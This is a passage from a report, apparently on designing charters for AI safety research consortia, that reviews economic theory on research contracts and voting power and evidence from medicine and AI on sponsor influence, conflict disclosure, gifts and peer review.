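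Researchers with freedom may also spend a funder's money on something other than the funded project. Lerner and Malmendier studied this problem in biotechnology in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2008 working paper, published in the American Economic Review in 2010). Pharmaceutical companies often pay smaller biotechnology firms for research, and those firms may divert effort to their other projects or to analyses of mainly academic interest.

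If the parties can name a lead drug candidate, they can specify the experiments in the contract. Otherwise, it may work better to give the funder the right to end the project at any time and, if it does so, to take broad rights to the results, including any side products.

Some invented figures show why this can work. Focused research is worth 10 to the funder and leaves the researchers with side benefits worth 3. Broader research is worth 3 to the funder and 5 to the researchers. If the funder terminates the project, it loses half the value of the main product but gains 40% of the value of the side benefits.

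| Type of research | Funder's value if it continues | Funder's value if it terminates | Funder's best choice | Researchers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 10 | 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 | Continue | 3 |
| Broader | 3 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | Terminate | 0 |

The termination right leads the researchers to choose focused work, when they would otherwise choose broader work and keep its benefit of 5. The funder would not terminate good work just to seize the rights, because it would lose more than it gained. With other figures, the contract may need an added payment on continuation or termination to produce the same result.

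Lerner and Malmendier examined 580 biotechnology agreements and found that 15% of contracts without a specifiable lead product combined unconditional termination rights with broad property rights, compared with 9% of the others. The difference persisted when they controlled for firm and contract characteristics. Termination rights without the broad property rights showed no such pattern, which supports their explanation. They could not completely rule out another explanation, that firms without a well-developed product have to accept harsher terms because they have less bargaining power.

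The sample leaves out universities, public bodies and contracts with three or more independent parties, so it contains nothing like an AI safety consortium. The theory also assumes that the funder wants the research to succeed. If the funder were an AI company, accurate results from focused research might damage its reputation and reduce its payoff by 5. Continuing would then be worth 5 to the company, while termination would still be worth 6.2 if taking over the rights let it keep the results private. The company would therefore terminate the study because the researchers had produced accurate results.

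Outsiders may also need broader research, as when a team finds that a weakness in the funder's product affects competitors' products too. A safety charter should therefore separate the right to stop paying from the right to take the results. The British department's contract for the Alignment Project partly does this. Either side can leave, but the recipient owns its results and the department receives a licence. Separating the rights weakens the threat against teams that misuse their grants, though a programme could partly offset this by paying in instalments for completed work.

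### Several funders and one research team

In common agency, one agent works for several principals with different aims. A research team with grants from a company, a government and a foundation is in this position, even if the three funders have had no contact with each other.

When several funders share control, each may leave the monitoring to the others. Aghion and Tirole analysed equal partners who want the same thing and share the return. Under their equations, a single funder becomes informed 33% of the time if B and b are both 1, α is 0.5, the researcher's effort costs e²/2 and each funder's monitoring costs E². Three funders who each receive a third of the benefit become informed only about 24% of the time between them. The researcher's effort rises from 0.67 to 0.76 because the funders are less likely to interfere. With a different cost of monitoring, however, adding funders can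 increase oversight.

Funders that want different things may compete to steer the team. Suppose a company would pay up to £600,000 for study A. An agency values study B at £400,000 and a foundation values it at £300,000, so B is worth £100,000 more than A to the funders as a whole. The agency offers £300,000 and the foundation £200,000, each hoping that the other will cover the rest. Their offers total £500,000, so the company can win with an offer of £550,000. None of the offers includes what B would be worth to people outside the programme.

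Funders can avoid this outcome by agreeing on a joint offer before they approach the team. The Alignment Project's shared application form and review are a step in that direction, but its funders may still score proposals by their own criteria.

Measurement can also distort the team's choices. In UNSW's example, a school that rewards teachers for test scores may draw their effort away from creativity, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a company that pays for each completed software tool could draw a team away from a foundation's open-ended question, even if the foundation pays more in total.

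Aghion and Tirole discuss conflicting principals only briefly and reach no general result. If several funders hold vetoes, they may block more of a team's proposals. Under looser rules, the team may play the funders off against one another. A charter that names one body to instruct the team reduces both risks, but whoever controls that body gains power.

### What a share of the votes is worth

If votes are based on contributions, as they are in EuroHPC, a partner's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power. The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting the coalitions that have enough votes to win but would lose if the partner left. The partner's index is its count divided by the sum of all partners' counts.

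Suppose partners A, B and C contribute 50, 30 and 20 and have votes in the same proportion. At a threshold of 67, three coalitions win:

- A and B have 80 votes, and both are decisive.
- A and C have 70 votes, and both are decisive.
- All three have 100 votes, but only A is decisive, because the other two would have just 50 without it.

A is decisive three times, and B and C are decisive once each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B pays 50% more than C but has the same share of power.

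At a threshold of 75, A and C can no longer win together. The only winning coalitions are A with B and all three partners together. A and B are decisive in both coalitions, and C is decisive in neither. The shares of voting power are therefore 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. C pays a fifth of the costs, but its vote can never change an outcome.

| Votes needed | A (50) | B (30) | C (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
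| 67 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 75 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 85 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A small partner that asks for a stricter threshold to protect itself might lose all its power. If the threshold is above 80, however, every decision needs all three partners, so the small partner has a veto. Partners should calculate the index for their actual contributions before they agree on a threshold, and again whenever someone joins or leaves.

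The value that the charter assigns to in-kind support can matter as much as the voting threshold. Suppose C contributes computing credits, and the partners value them at 30 instead of 20. The total rises to 110 votes, so a 75% threshold requires 82.5. A and B together have only 80, so they now need C's consent. A change in C's price list could therefore give C a veto where it previously had no power.

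The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, but two AI companies may usually vote together, and a government may never side with a particular partner. The index also does not measure real authority. If C has an index of zero but is the only partner with the AI model under study, it may still influence the programme more than A does. Because only members vote, the index gives no weight to the public.

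### Predictions that data could test

All of these theories except the Banzhaf index describe how people respond to incentives. The index can also be tested if we assume that power affects outcomes. The comparisons below could show whether the predictions hold for research programmes.

| Prediction | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Close supervision reduces researchers' initiative | Compare the number and variety of a team's ideas before and after a funder adds supervisors | Funders may supervise weaker teams more closely |
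| Ideas kept at universities lead to more varied research | Compare the later work that cites similar university-held and company-held ideas | Companies may acquire ideas that already have a narrow use |
| Vague research tasks lead to termination with broad rights | Code the terms of AI safety contracts as Lerner and Malmendier did for biotechnology | Few such contracts are public |
| Several funders check less than one | Count reviews and audits of comparable projects | Large projects attract more funders and more checks |
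| Partners with a higher Banzhaf index get more of what they want | Compare partners' first proposals with the final decisions | Partners may propose only what they expect to pass |

Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its core business. This fits their prediction about narrow development, but they consider it suggestive rather than a sharp test of their theory.

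Real authority is the hardest of these concepts to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not make proposals they expect their superiors to reject. Counting a consortium's vetoes has the same problem. Aghion and Tirole also suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek.

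## Statistical studies of sponsors, contracts and research topics

Since the 1990s, medical researchers have counted published papers, trial protocols and funding statements, mainly to learn whether a drug looks better when its manufacturer pays for the test. These counts cannot include proposals that researchers never made.

### Sponsored studies and favourable results

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

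| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

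A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies had favourable results 27% more often than other studies. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion.

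Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and unsponsored studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). A charter that relies on reviewers to make these usual checks of method could therefore miss a sponsor's influence. But companies may also pay mostly for tests of products they have good reason to think will work, and comparing sponsored with unsponsored studies cannot rule that out.

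More recent figures have the same weakness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had another funder. The difference might arise because a second funder restrains the first, or equally because companies seek partners for their less promising products. Highly cited trials are also probably more successful than average, so neither percentage describes trials in general.

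Payments to investigators may matter separately from funding for the study. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reports research by Ahn, Keyhani and colleagues, who found that more than half of the lead investigators in drug trials had financial ties to the industry. These ties were associated with positive results even after the researchers allowed for industry funding of the trial. A programme that declares its funders but not its investigators' consulting income would leave out financial ties of this kind.

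### Which questions sponsors pay for

Evidence on how sponsors influence research agendas is broader but less exact. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018) is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without combining the results into one figure. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues searched for studies from any field up to September 2017 and found 36.

Nineteen of the 36 compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Food companies, for example, typically fund studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, according to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. A company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it, but has less to gain from advice to eat differently. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by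 Fabbri, in which 40% of food-industry projects were about lack of exercise as a health risk and 10% were about highly processed food.

Seven studies used companies' internal documents to show how the companies had tried to reshape whole fields by promoting topics that supported their legal and policy positions. These studies provide the best evidence of intent but weak evidence of how common such plans are, because internal documents often become public only after a company is sued.

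The other ten relied on surveys and interviews. Researchers generally knew that sponsorship could affect their priorities, but they may not notice when it does. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* raises this objection to surveys. It also notes that some studies of university research found that work with industry skewed academic agendas towards private needs, while others found no significant skew. The pattern across sponsored projects is therefore clearer than the effect of sponsorship on individual researchers.

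### Publication rights that readers never see

A sponsor that cannot change a result may still be able to stop its publication. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) looked for this power in 647 protocols (the detailed plans of clinical trials). All the trials had some industry support, and six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003.

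Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of these (86%), the company had the right to disapprove a manuscript or at least to review it. Kasenda and colleagues meant to count the two rights separately but merged them because the wording was often ambiguous, so the 86% does not show how often companies could refuse publication. The share of all 647 protocols is 61%, although the paper's discussion section reads as if it were 86%.

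A smaller study gives a better idea of how often sponsors could refuse publication. According to Kasenda and colleagues, Gøtzsche and others examined 88 Danish protocols from 1994–95 and 2004 and found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

Kasenda and colleagues then compared protocols with the resulting papers. Of the 268 papers they found for trials whose publication agreement they could read, 197 (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 papers the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols gave the company a right to review or disapprove. Only seven of the 28 papers from trials without restrictions mentioned the freedom to publish. Some authors may have hidden restrictions, but many probably just did not think the subject belonged in the paper.

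The study could not show how companies used their rights. Trials with restrictions were published less often than trials without them (61% against 72%), but only 39 trials had no restrictions, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Kasenda and colleagues also saw protocols, not contracts, and practice may have changed since 2003. Still, the comparison shows that readers cannot infer a sponsor's rights from a paper. A charter can provide a simple remedy by requiring every paper to state who had the right to review, delay or refuse it.

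### Company money in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), an early work on technology companies' funding of academics, compared these companies to the tobacco industry. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT's release and the rapid growth in spending that followed.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted funding statements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. From 2018 to 2022, public or non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers, and 39% named no funder.

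The 9% is a minimum because it includes only funding that authors chose to acknowledge, and a company's own staff may see no reason to acknowledge their employer's funding. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not cover it. Counting authors' financial ties gives much higher figures than counting grants. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications, in leading AI journals, had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

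Estimates of industry ties in social media research depend heavily on whether one counts all ties or only those visible in the papers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found that 49% of the papers had such a tie within the period covered by the journal's disclosure policy, but readers could find a tie anywhere in the paper in only 20% of cases. Among 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

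Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the industry support, measured in years. But researchers with ties often judged other researchers' work. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had a tie, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that 11% of the papers handled by editors with industry ties came from the editor's own recent co-authors, whereas editors without ties handled no such papers. A programme that asks reviewers only about money would miss conflicts that arise from recent co-authorship.

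From these figures, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that at most one paper in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named. It also counts one past collaboration by one of ten authors as a tie, even with a company whose platform the paper does not discuss. However, public records missed most of the funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that the public data used for everyone else showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The count of ties is therefore probably too low, but it does not measure how many of them affected anyone's judgement.

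### Safety topics at companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities publish on. Their sample contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a share of it.

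Companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight high-risk subjects, which appeared in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. They describe this as severe neglect by the companies. The counts for each subject support a milder conclusion when expressed as shares of the 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers that remain after the adjustment for authorship.

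| Subject | University papers | Share of university output | Company papers | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
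| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the whole gap between companies and universities. Relative to their output, companies published slightly more than universities on the other five subjects combined, and twice as much on accuracy. Customers complain about inaccurate answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy. Both groups published little on most of these subjects, which is more striking than the gap between them.

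Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words, and publication counts leave out unpublished company research, which could include regular work on persuasion. Outsiders cannot use or check such work, so for the public the effect is much the same as if it had not been done. To fix this, however, a charter would need a duty to publish rather than a new research topic in the call for proposals.

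### Selection, influence and access

The same skew in topics can arise in three ways. A company's money may change what researchers study (influence). The company may instead fund people who already wanted to study topics that suit it (selection). Or its own researchers may specialise in problems that only they have the models or data to study (access).

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. They state that they cannot separate influence from selection. The pattern could arise because companies prefer to study users' choices instead of their own designs, or because psychologists who study false headlines approached the companies for data.

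Access to models and data explains part of the pattern in AI. Developers can inspect and retrain their unreleased models, which helps explain why they publish on alignment and pre-release testing. But they also hold the records of how millions of people use their products. If access alone determined topics, companies would also lead research on deployed systems, but they do not lead on most of the deployment subjects that Strauss and colleagues counted. Either companies are less interested in those questions or they publish less of what they find.

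A study's topic is a poor guide to its sponsor's interests. Misinformation was over-represented in social media research with industry ties and under-represented among AI companies' papers. Both patterns could serve the companies, because a study of why users share false stories draws attention away from the platform, while a study of false text written by a chatbot draws attention to the product. A useful count would therefore classify each study by both its subject and how much an unwelcome finding would harm the sponsor.

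A company can change the balance of research in a field by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes topic and nobody interferes with a result. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, 40 on the inner workings of AI models and 60 on the faults of released products. The company then gives grants to 20 of the first group, which allow them to write three papers a year each. The field now produces 80 papers a year on inner workings and still produces 60 on product faults, so the share on product faults falls from 60% to 43%. Rules that protect grantees from pressure would not prevent this, but a selection panel independent of the company might.

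### Designs that can separate them

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) largely controls for selection by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs, which different sponsors often test. Wyeth, for instance, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, compared with one of three trials with other funding.

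Oostrom found that, in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer. Oostrom also confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with. Simple comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored trials therefore mix the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship.

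Most of the 49% gap arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, length and patients explained little of it. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly in advance, although other norms were changing at the same time. The comparison still assumes that trials of the same drugs by different sponsors are equally fair tests, and some differences in trial design may not show in the data.

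An AI safety programme could come closer to an experiment by choosing at random which backer pays for each approved project. Selection could not then explain later differences, because no backer would have picked its projects. The comparison would also need:

- a record of each team's topics before it applied, including the teams that the programme rejected
- a definition, fixed in advance, of what counts as a change of topic or an unwelcome result
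- people to classify the projects without knowing who paid for them
- equal access to models for both groups, so that the comparison measures the effect of the money alone

The Alignment Project could not run this comparison under its published rules if backers pick projects by their own criteria. It is also small, and with 60 grants split evenly between company and public money, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to about 83% in the share of projects that avoid testing a backer's products. To detect smaller effects, several programmes would have to use the same definitions and pool their records.

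A less demanding option is to compare projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be similar in quality. This would show how a grant affects a team's later topics. It would show whether company and government grants have different effects only if the programme also recorded who paid for what and had enough projects funded by each.

### How far the medical evidence carries over

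The medical figures should not be applied to AI safety. Calculating a 27% or 49% difference requires a standard measure of success, such as a depression scale that every trial uses. AI safety has no comparable measure, and it is often unclear which result a company would prefer. Strauss and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic published an account of people using its model Claude for fraud and political influence operations. Such a report exposes a weakness but can also improve a company's reputation for candour.

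Another difference is that a drug's molecule is the same whoever pays for the study, while an AI company controls access to its model. Researchers may therefore be unable to repeat the same test under another sponsor. Oostrom's design would work best on open-weight models, which are not always the ones that matter most for safety.

Medicine also has better records for detecting unreported results. According to the James Lind Library, Chan and colleagues compared 274 protocols from a Danish ethics committee with the resulting reports and found systematic gaps in the outcomes reported, although the studies' investigators denied suppressing data. Other researchers compared published trials with the US drug regulator's files. Few AI safety studies have a registered plan, and no regulator holds a complete set of the studies, so selective publication could be just as common in AI safety and much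 harder to detect.

In AI research, as in drug research, a sponsor with a stake in the answer and some control over the release of results can distort the published record without falsifying anything, and ordinary checks of method will not reveal it. Programmes therefore have reason to register studies when they approve them and to require a public explanation for each one that ends without a paper. These steps would also create the records that later statistical work needs.

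The medical studies are less useful for assessing sovereign partners because they usually put government-funded trials in the comparison group, as examples of research without a commercial stake. These designs therefore cannot detect a government's own influence. For example, if a government and a company both discouraged the same line of AI safety research, a comparison of their grantees would show no difference between them. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a scoping review that aimed to establish how much literature exists on government influence and where the gaps are.

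## Experiments on disclosure, gifts and peer review

Random assignment removes the selection problem that weakens most statistical studies of sponsorship. If researchers randomly choose which reviewers learn of an applicant's financial ties, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in their scores must come from the information. This method suits small interventions, such as a note to a reviewer or a small gift, but is unlikely to be used for a five-year partnership with a government.

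### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure makes advice worse. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each was worth between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators written suggestions.

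One group of advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The other two earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those groups a note below the adviser's suggestion disclosed this. The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
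|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew of it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect (strategic exaggeration), or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). The estimators did not discount the suggestions enough to make up for the added exaggeration, and their errors were 30% larger with disclosure than without it. The differences in suggestions and errors were statistically significant, while the fall in earnings narrowly missed significance.

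The students generally underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, and the larger errors came from guessing too high for some jars and too low for others. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate than that it leads listeners to guess too high.

Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further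 experiments on strategic exaggeration and moral licensing.

Other laboratory results are more favourable to disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition offers little protection to a consortium that depends on one company for a model.

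These results weaken the case for disclosure as the only safeguard against a conflicted adviser. The coin-jar experiment resembles a consortium in which only one company can inspect the AI model. Suppose the company's engineer discloses who employs her and then tells the panel that a proposed test would take a year. The panel knows it should be sceptical, but it cannot tell whether the test would really take two months or eleven. A rule that lets an outside engineer check the estimate would help the panel more than the disclosure does.

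The experiments did not test disclosure to a chair who can then exclude the adviser, which is how recusal usually begins. An experiment by Cain and Moore, described in Cain's dissertation, bears on what a conflicted person may say before leaving. They asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some of the students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

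This supports GovAI's rule that people with strong conflicts should give no input. It also suggests that removing a conflicted reviewer's score after other members have read it, as the chair does in the invented record of Proposal 27, cannot fully undo the score's effect.

### A small gift at someone else's expense

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, tested whether a small gift sways someone who is deciding for a third party. The study had 740 participants, according to the American Economic Association. The results below are from their 2012 working paper of the same title, so the published figures may differ slightly.

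In each round, a decision-maker bought one of two products for a client and received the same wage either way. The products were simple lotteries, so everyone could see which was better. Before the choice, one of the two sellers could keep a token or give it to the decision-maker, for whom it doubled in value. The players were anonymous and changed partners after every round. In the main version, neither the client nor the sellers learned which product the decision-maker had bought, so favouring the giver brought no reward.

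Without gifts, decision-makers chose the product the client preferred 92% of the time. They chose a clearly worse product less than 10% of the time, but almost 50% of the time if its seller had given them the token. When a seller could have given the token but kept it, decision-makers chose that seller's product less than 60% of the time even if it was the better one, compared with more than 90% when gifts were impossible.

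Decision-makers estimated fairly accurately how often they had chosen what the client wanted, so they were not simply unaware of the effect. When they bought for themselves, the gift had less influence, and none if the giver's product was much worse.

Malmendier and Schmidt then tried several remedies:

- Disclosure had little effect. Decision-makers behaved much the same when the client learned about the gift and the choice.
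- A gift three times as large had less influence. Decision-makers favoured the giver 50% of the time, compared with 68% for the small gift.
- Sharing profits with the decision-maker reduced the gift's influence, but clients offered this only 30% of the time. When they could have offered it and did not, the gift had more influence than before.

The result for large gifts is a weak argument against limiting their value. Malmendier and Schmidt themselves cite a field experiment by Falk, who sent 10,000 letters asking for donations to charity. A small gift enclosed with the letter raised the frequency of donations by 17%, and a large one by 75%. A charter that caps gifts should therefore keep the cap, but its drafters should not assume that gifts below it are harmless.

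The experiment supports banning personal gifts to panel members, who choose on behalf of others, and weakens the case for only requiring members to declare them. A reviewer who receives free credits from a company for her own laboratory is in a similar position to the decision-maker in the experiment. The experiment did not test support for a whole institution, or credits that a team needs for an approved study. Malmendier and Schmidt propose that a gift creates a bond when it exceeds what the recipient expected. If that is right, credits that the programme allocates by a published formula should create less obligation than credits a company hands out at its discretion.

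The experiment also ruled out the possibility of future gifts, whereas researchers may hope that a company will renew their access. Malmendier and Schmidt cite laboratory work by Abbink and colleagues in which repeated dealings between the same people sustained bribery, while staff rotation reduced it significantly. This finding gives some support to fixed terms for panel members and for the officials who deal with a particular company.

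### The same trial with a different funder

A funding statement can help readers only if they know how to interpret it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave American physicians summaries of trials of three fictional drugs. The trials had high, medium or low methodological rigour. Each summary either named no funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named a large drug company and disclosed that the lead author had financial ties to it. The combinations of drug, rigour and funding made 27 versions, and each physician read three.

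Physicians noticed the differences in rigour but also trusted industry-funded trials less, even when they were rigorous. American Medical News (2012) reported that physicians were nearly 30% less likely to have confidence in an industry-funded trial than in the same trial with no funder named. They were also about half as likely to prescribe the drug when industry funded the trial as when the NIH did. These figures are probably odds ratios, which would make the differences in the share of physicians smaller than they appear.

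Two trials with similar designs did not confirm the effect (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*; Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*).

| | Kesselheim and colleagues | Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | Tijdink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 269 American internists | 354 French general practitioners | 395 Dutch psychiatrists |
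| Material | Three invented summaries each | One real summary each, from a set of 75 | One invented summary each |
| Readers knew the aim | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of naming an industry funder | Lower confidence | No large effect | No significant effect |

*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary from NEJM, which also published Kesselheim's study, reports that the participants knew it was about funding disclosures. They also saw several summaries, which made the labels easy to compare. Some may have given the answer they thought a careful physician should give. This could explain why the other two trials found less of an effect, although they also differed in country, specialty and the wording of the label. The French trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so a modest loss of confidence remains possible. The Dutch psychiatrists mostly agreed that companies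 can influence results, but a company's name did not significantly change their rating of the summary they read.

It is also unclear how much readers should discount industry-funded trials. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues worried that physicians would ignore good industry trials, and argued that rigour should matter more than the funder. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* responds that some discount may be rational, because readers cannot see withheld data or unpublished trials. Observational studies of sponsorship partly support this argument, but a funder's name does not show whether anyone withheld data in a particular study.

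The evidence that funding statements change readers' judgements is therefore mixed, and the evidence that they improve those judgements is weaker. These experiments varied the funder's name and the authors' ties, but not the funder's rights. A statement that a company could have delayed or blocked the paper might affect readers more, but this is untested.

The high confidence in NIH-funded trials also matters for programmes with a government partner. If readers of AI safety research react the same way, a government's name could make a study seem more credible even when that government helped keep an awkward question from being studied.

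### Reviewers who know about the conflict

In *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment during normal peer review at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts over more than three years. Software emailed the manuscript authors' full declarations of interest to some reviewers but not others. Most manuscripts went to reviewers in both groups, so John and colleagues could compare the two groups' scores for the same manuscript.

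The declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who received them gave an average score of 2.74, and the others gave 2.70. For manuscripts with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so the informed reviewers were, if anything, slightly more generous. The journal's editors had earlier said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size, and the plausible range for the effect on conflicted papers ran from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.26.

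Most reviewers had read the declarations, and 78% of those who answered a later survey remembered them. Reviewers also considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. John and colleagues suggest that they lacked guidance on whether to lower the score, examine the methods more closely or ask for another opinion. Løberg offered another explanation in an interview with the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2020). Reviewers may judge quality by whether the authors did the work correctly, in which case a conflict would affect how far they trust a paper but not how they score it.

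This weakens the case for a rule that only passes applicants' declarations to reviewers. A charter could instead attach an action to each kind of declaration. For example, if an applicant owns shares in the company whose model she will test, the proposal could go to an additional reviewer who checks only the methods. John and colleagues suggest something similar for journals but did not test it. Their result does not show whether declarations help the editor or panel chair, who sees many more cases than any one reviewer.

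A programme can also disclose reviewers' names to applicants. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* reports an older trial at the medical journal *BMJ* in which researchers asked some reviewers to let authors know their names. This had no important effect on the quality of the reviews or on the recommendations, but it made reviewers significantly more likely to decline the work. A programme that names its reviewers should therefore expect to need a longer list of candidates. The trial did not test the milder rule of publishing reviewers' names after the round closes without linking them to proposals.

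### From students and physicians to research boards

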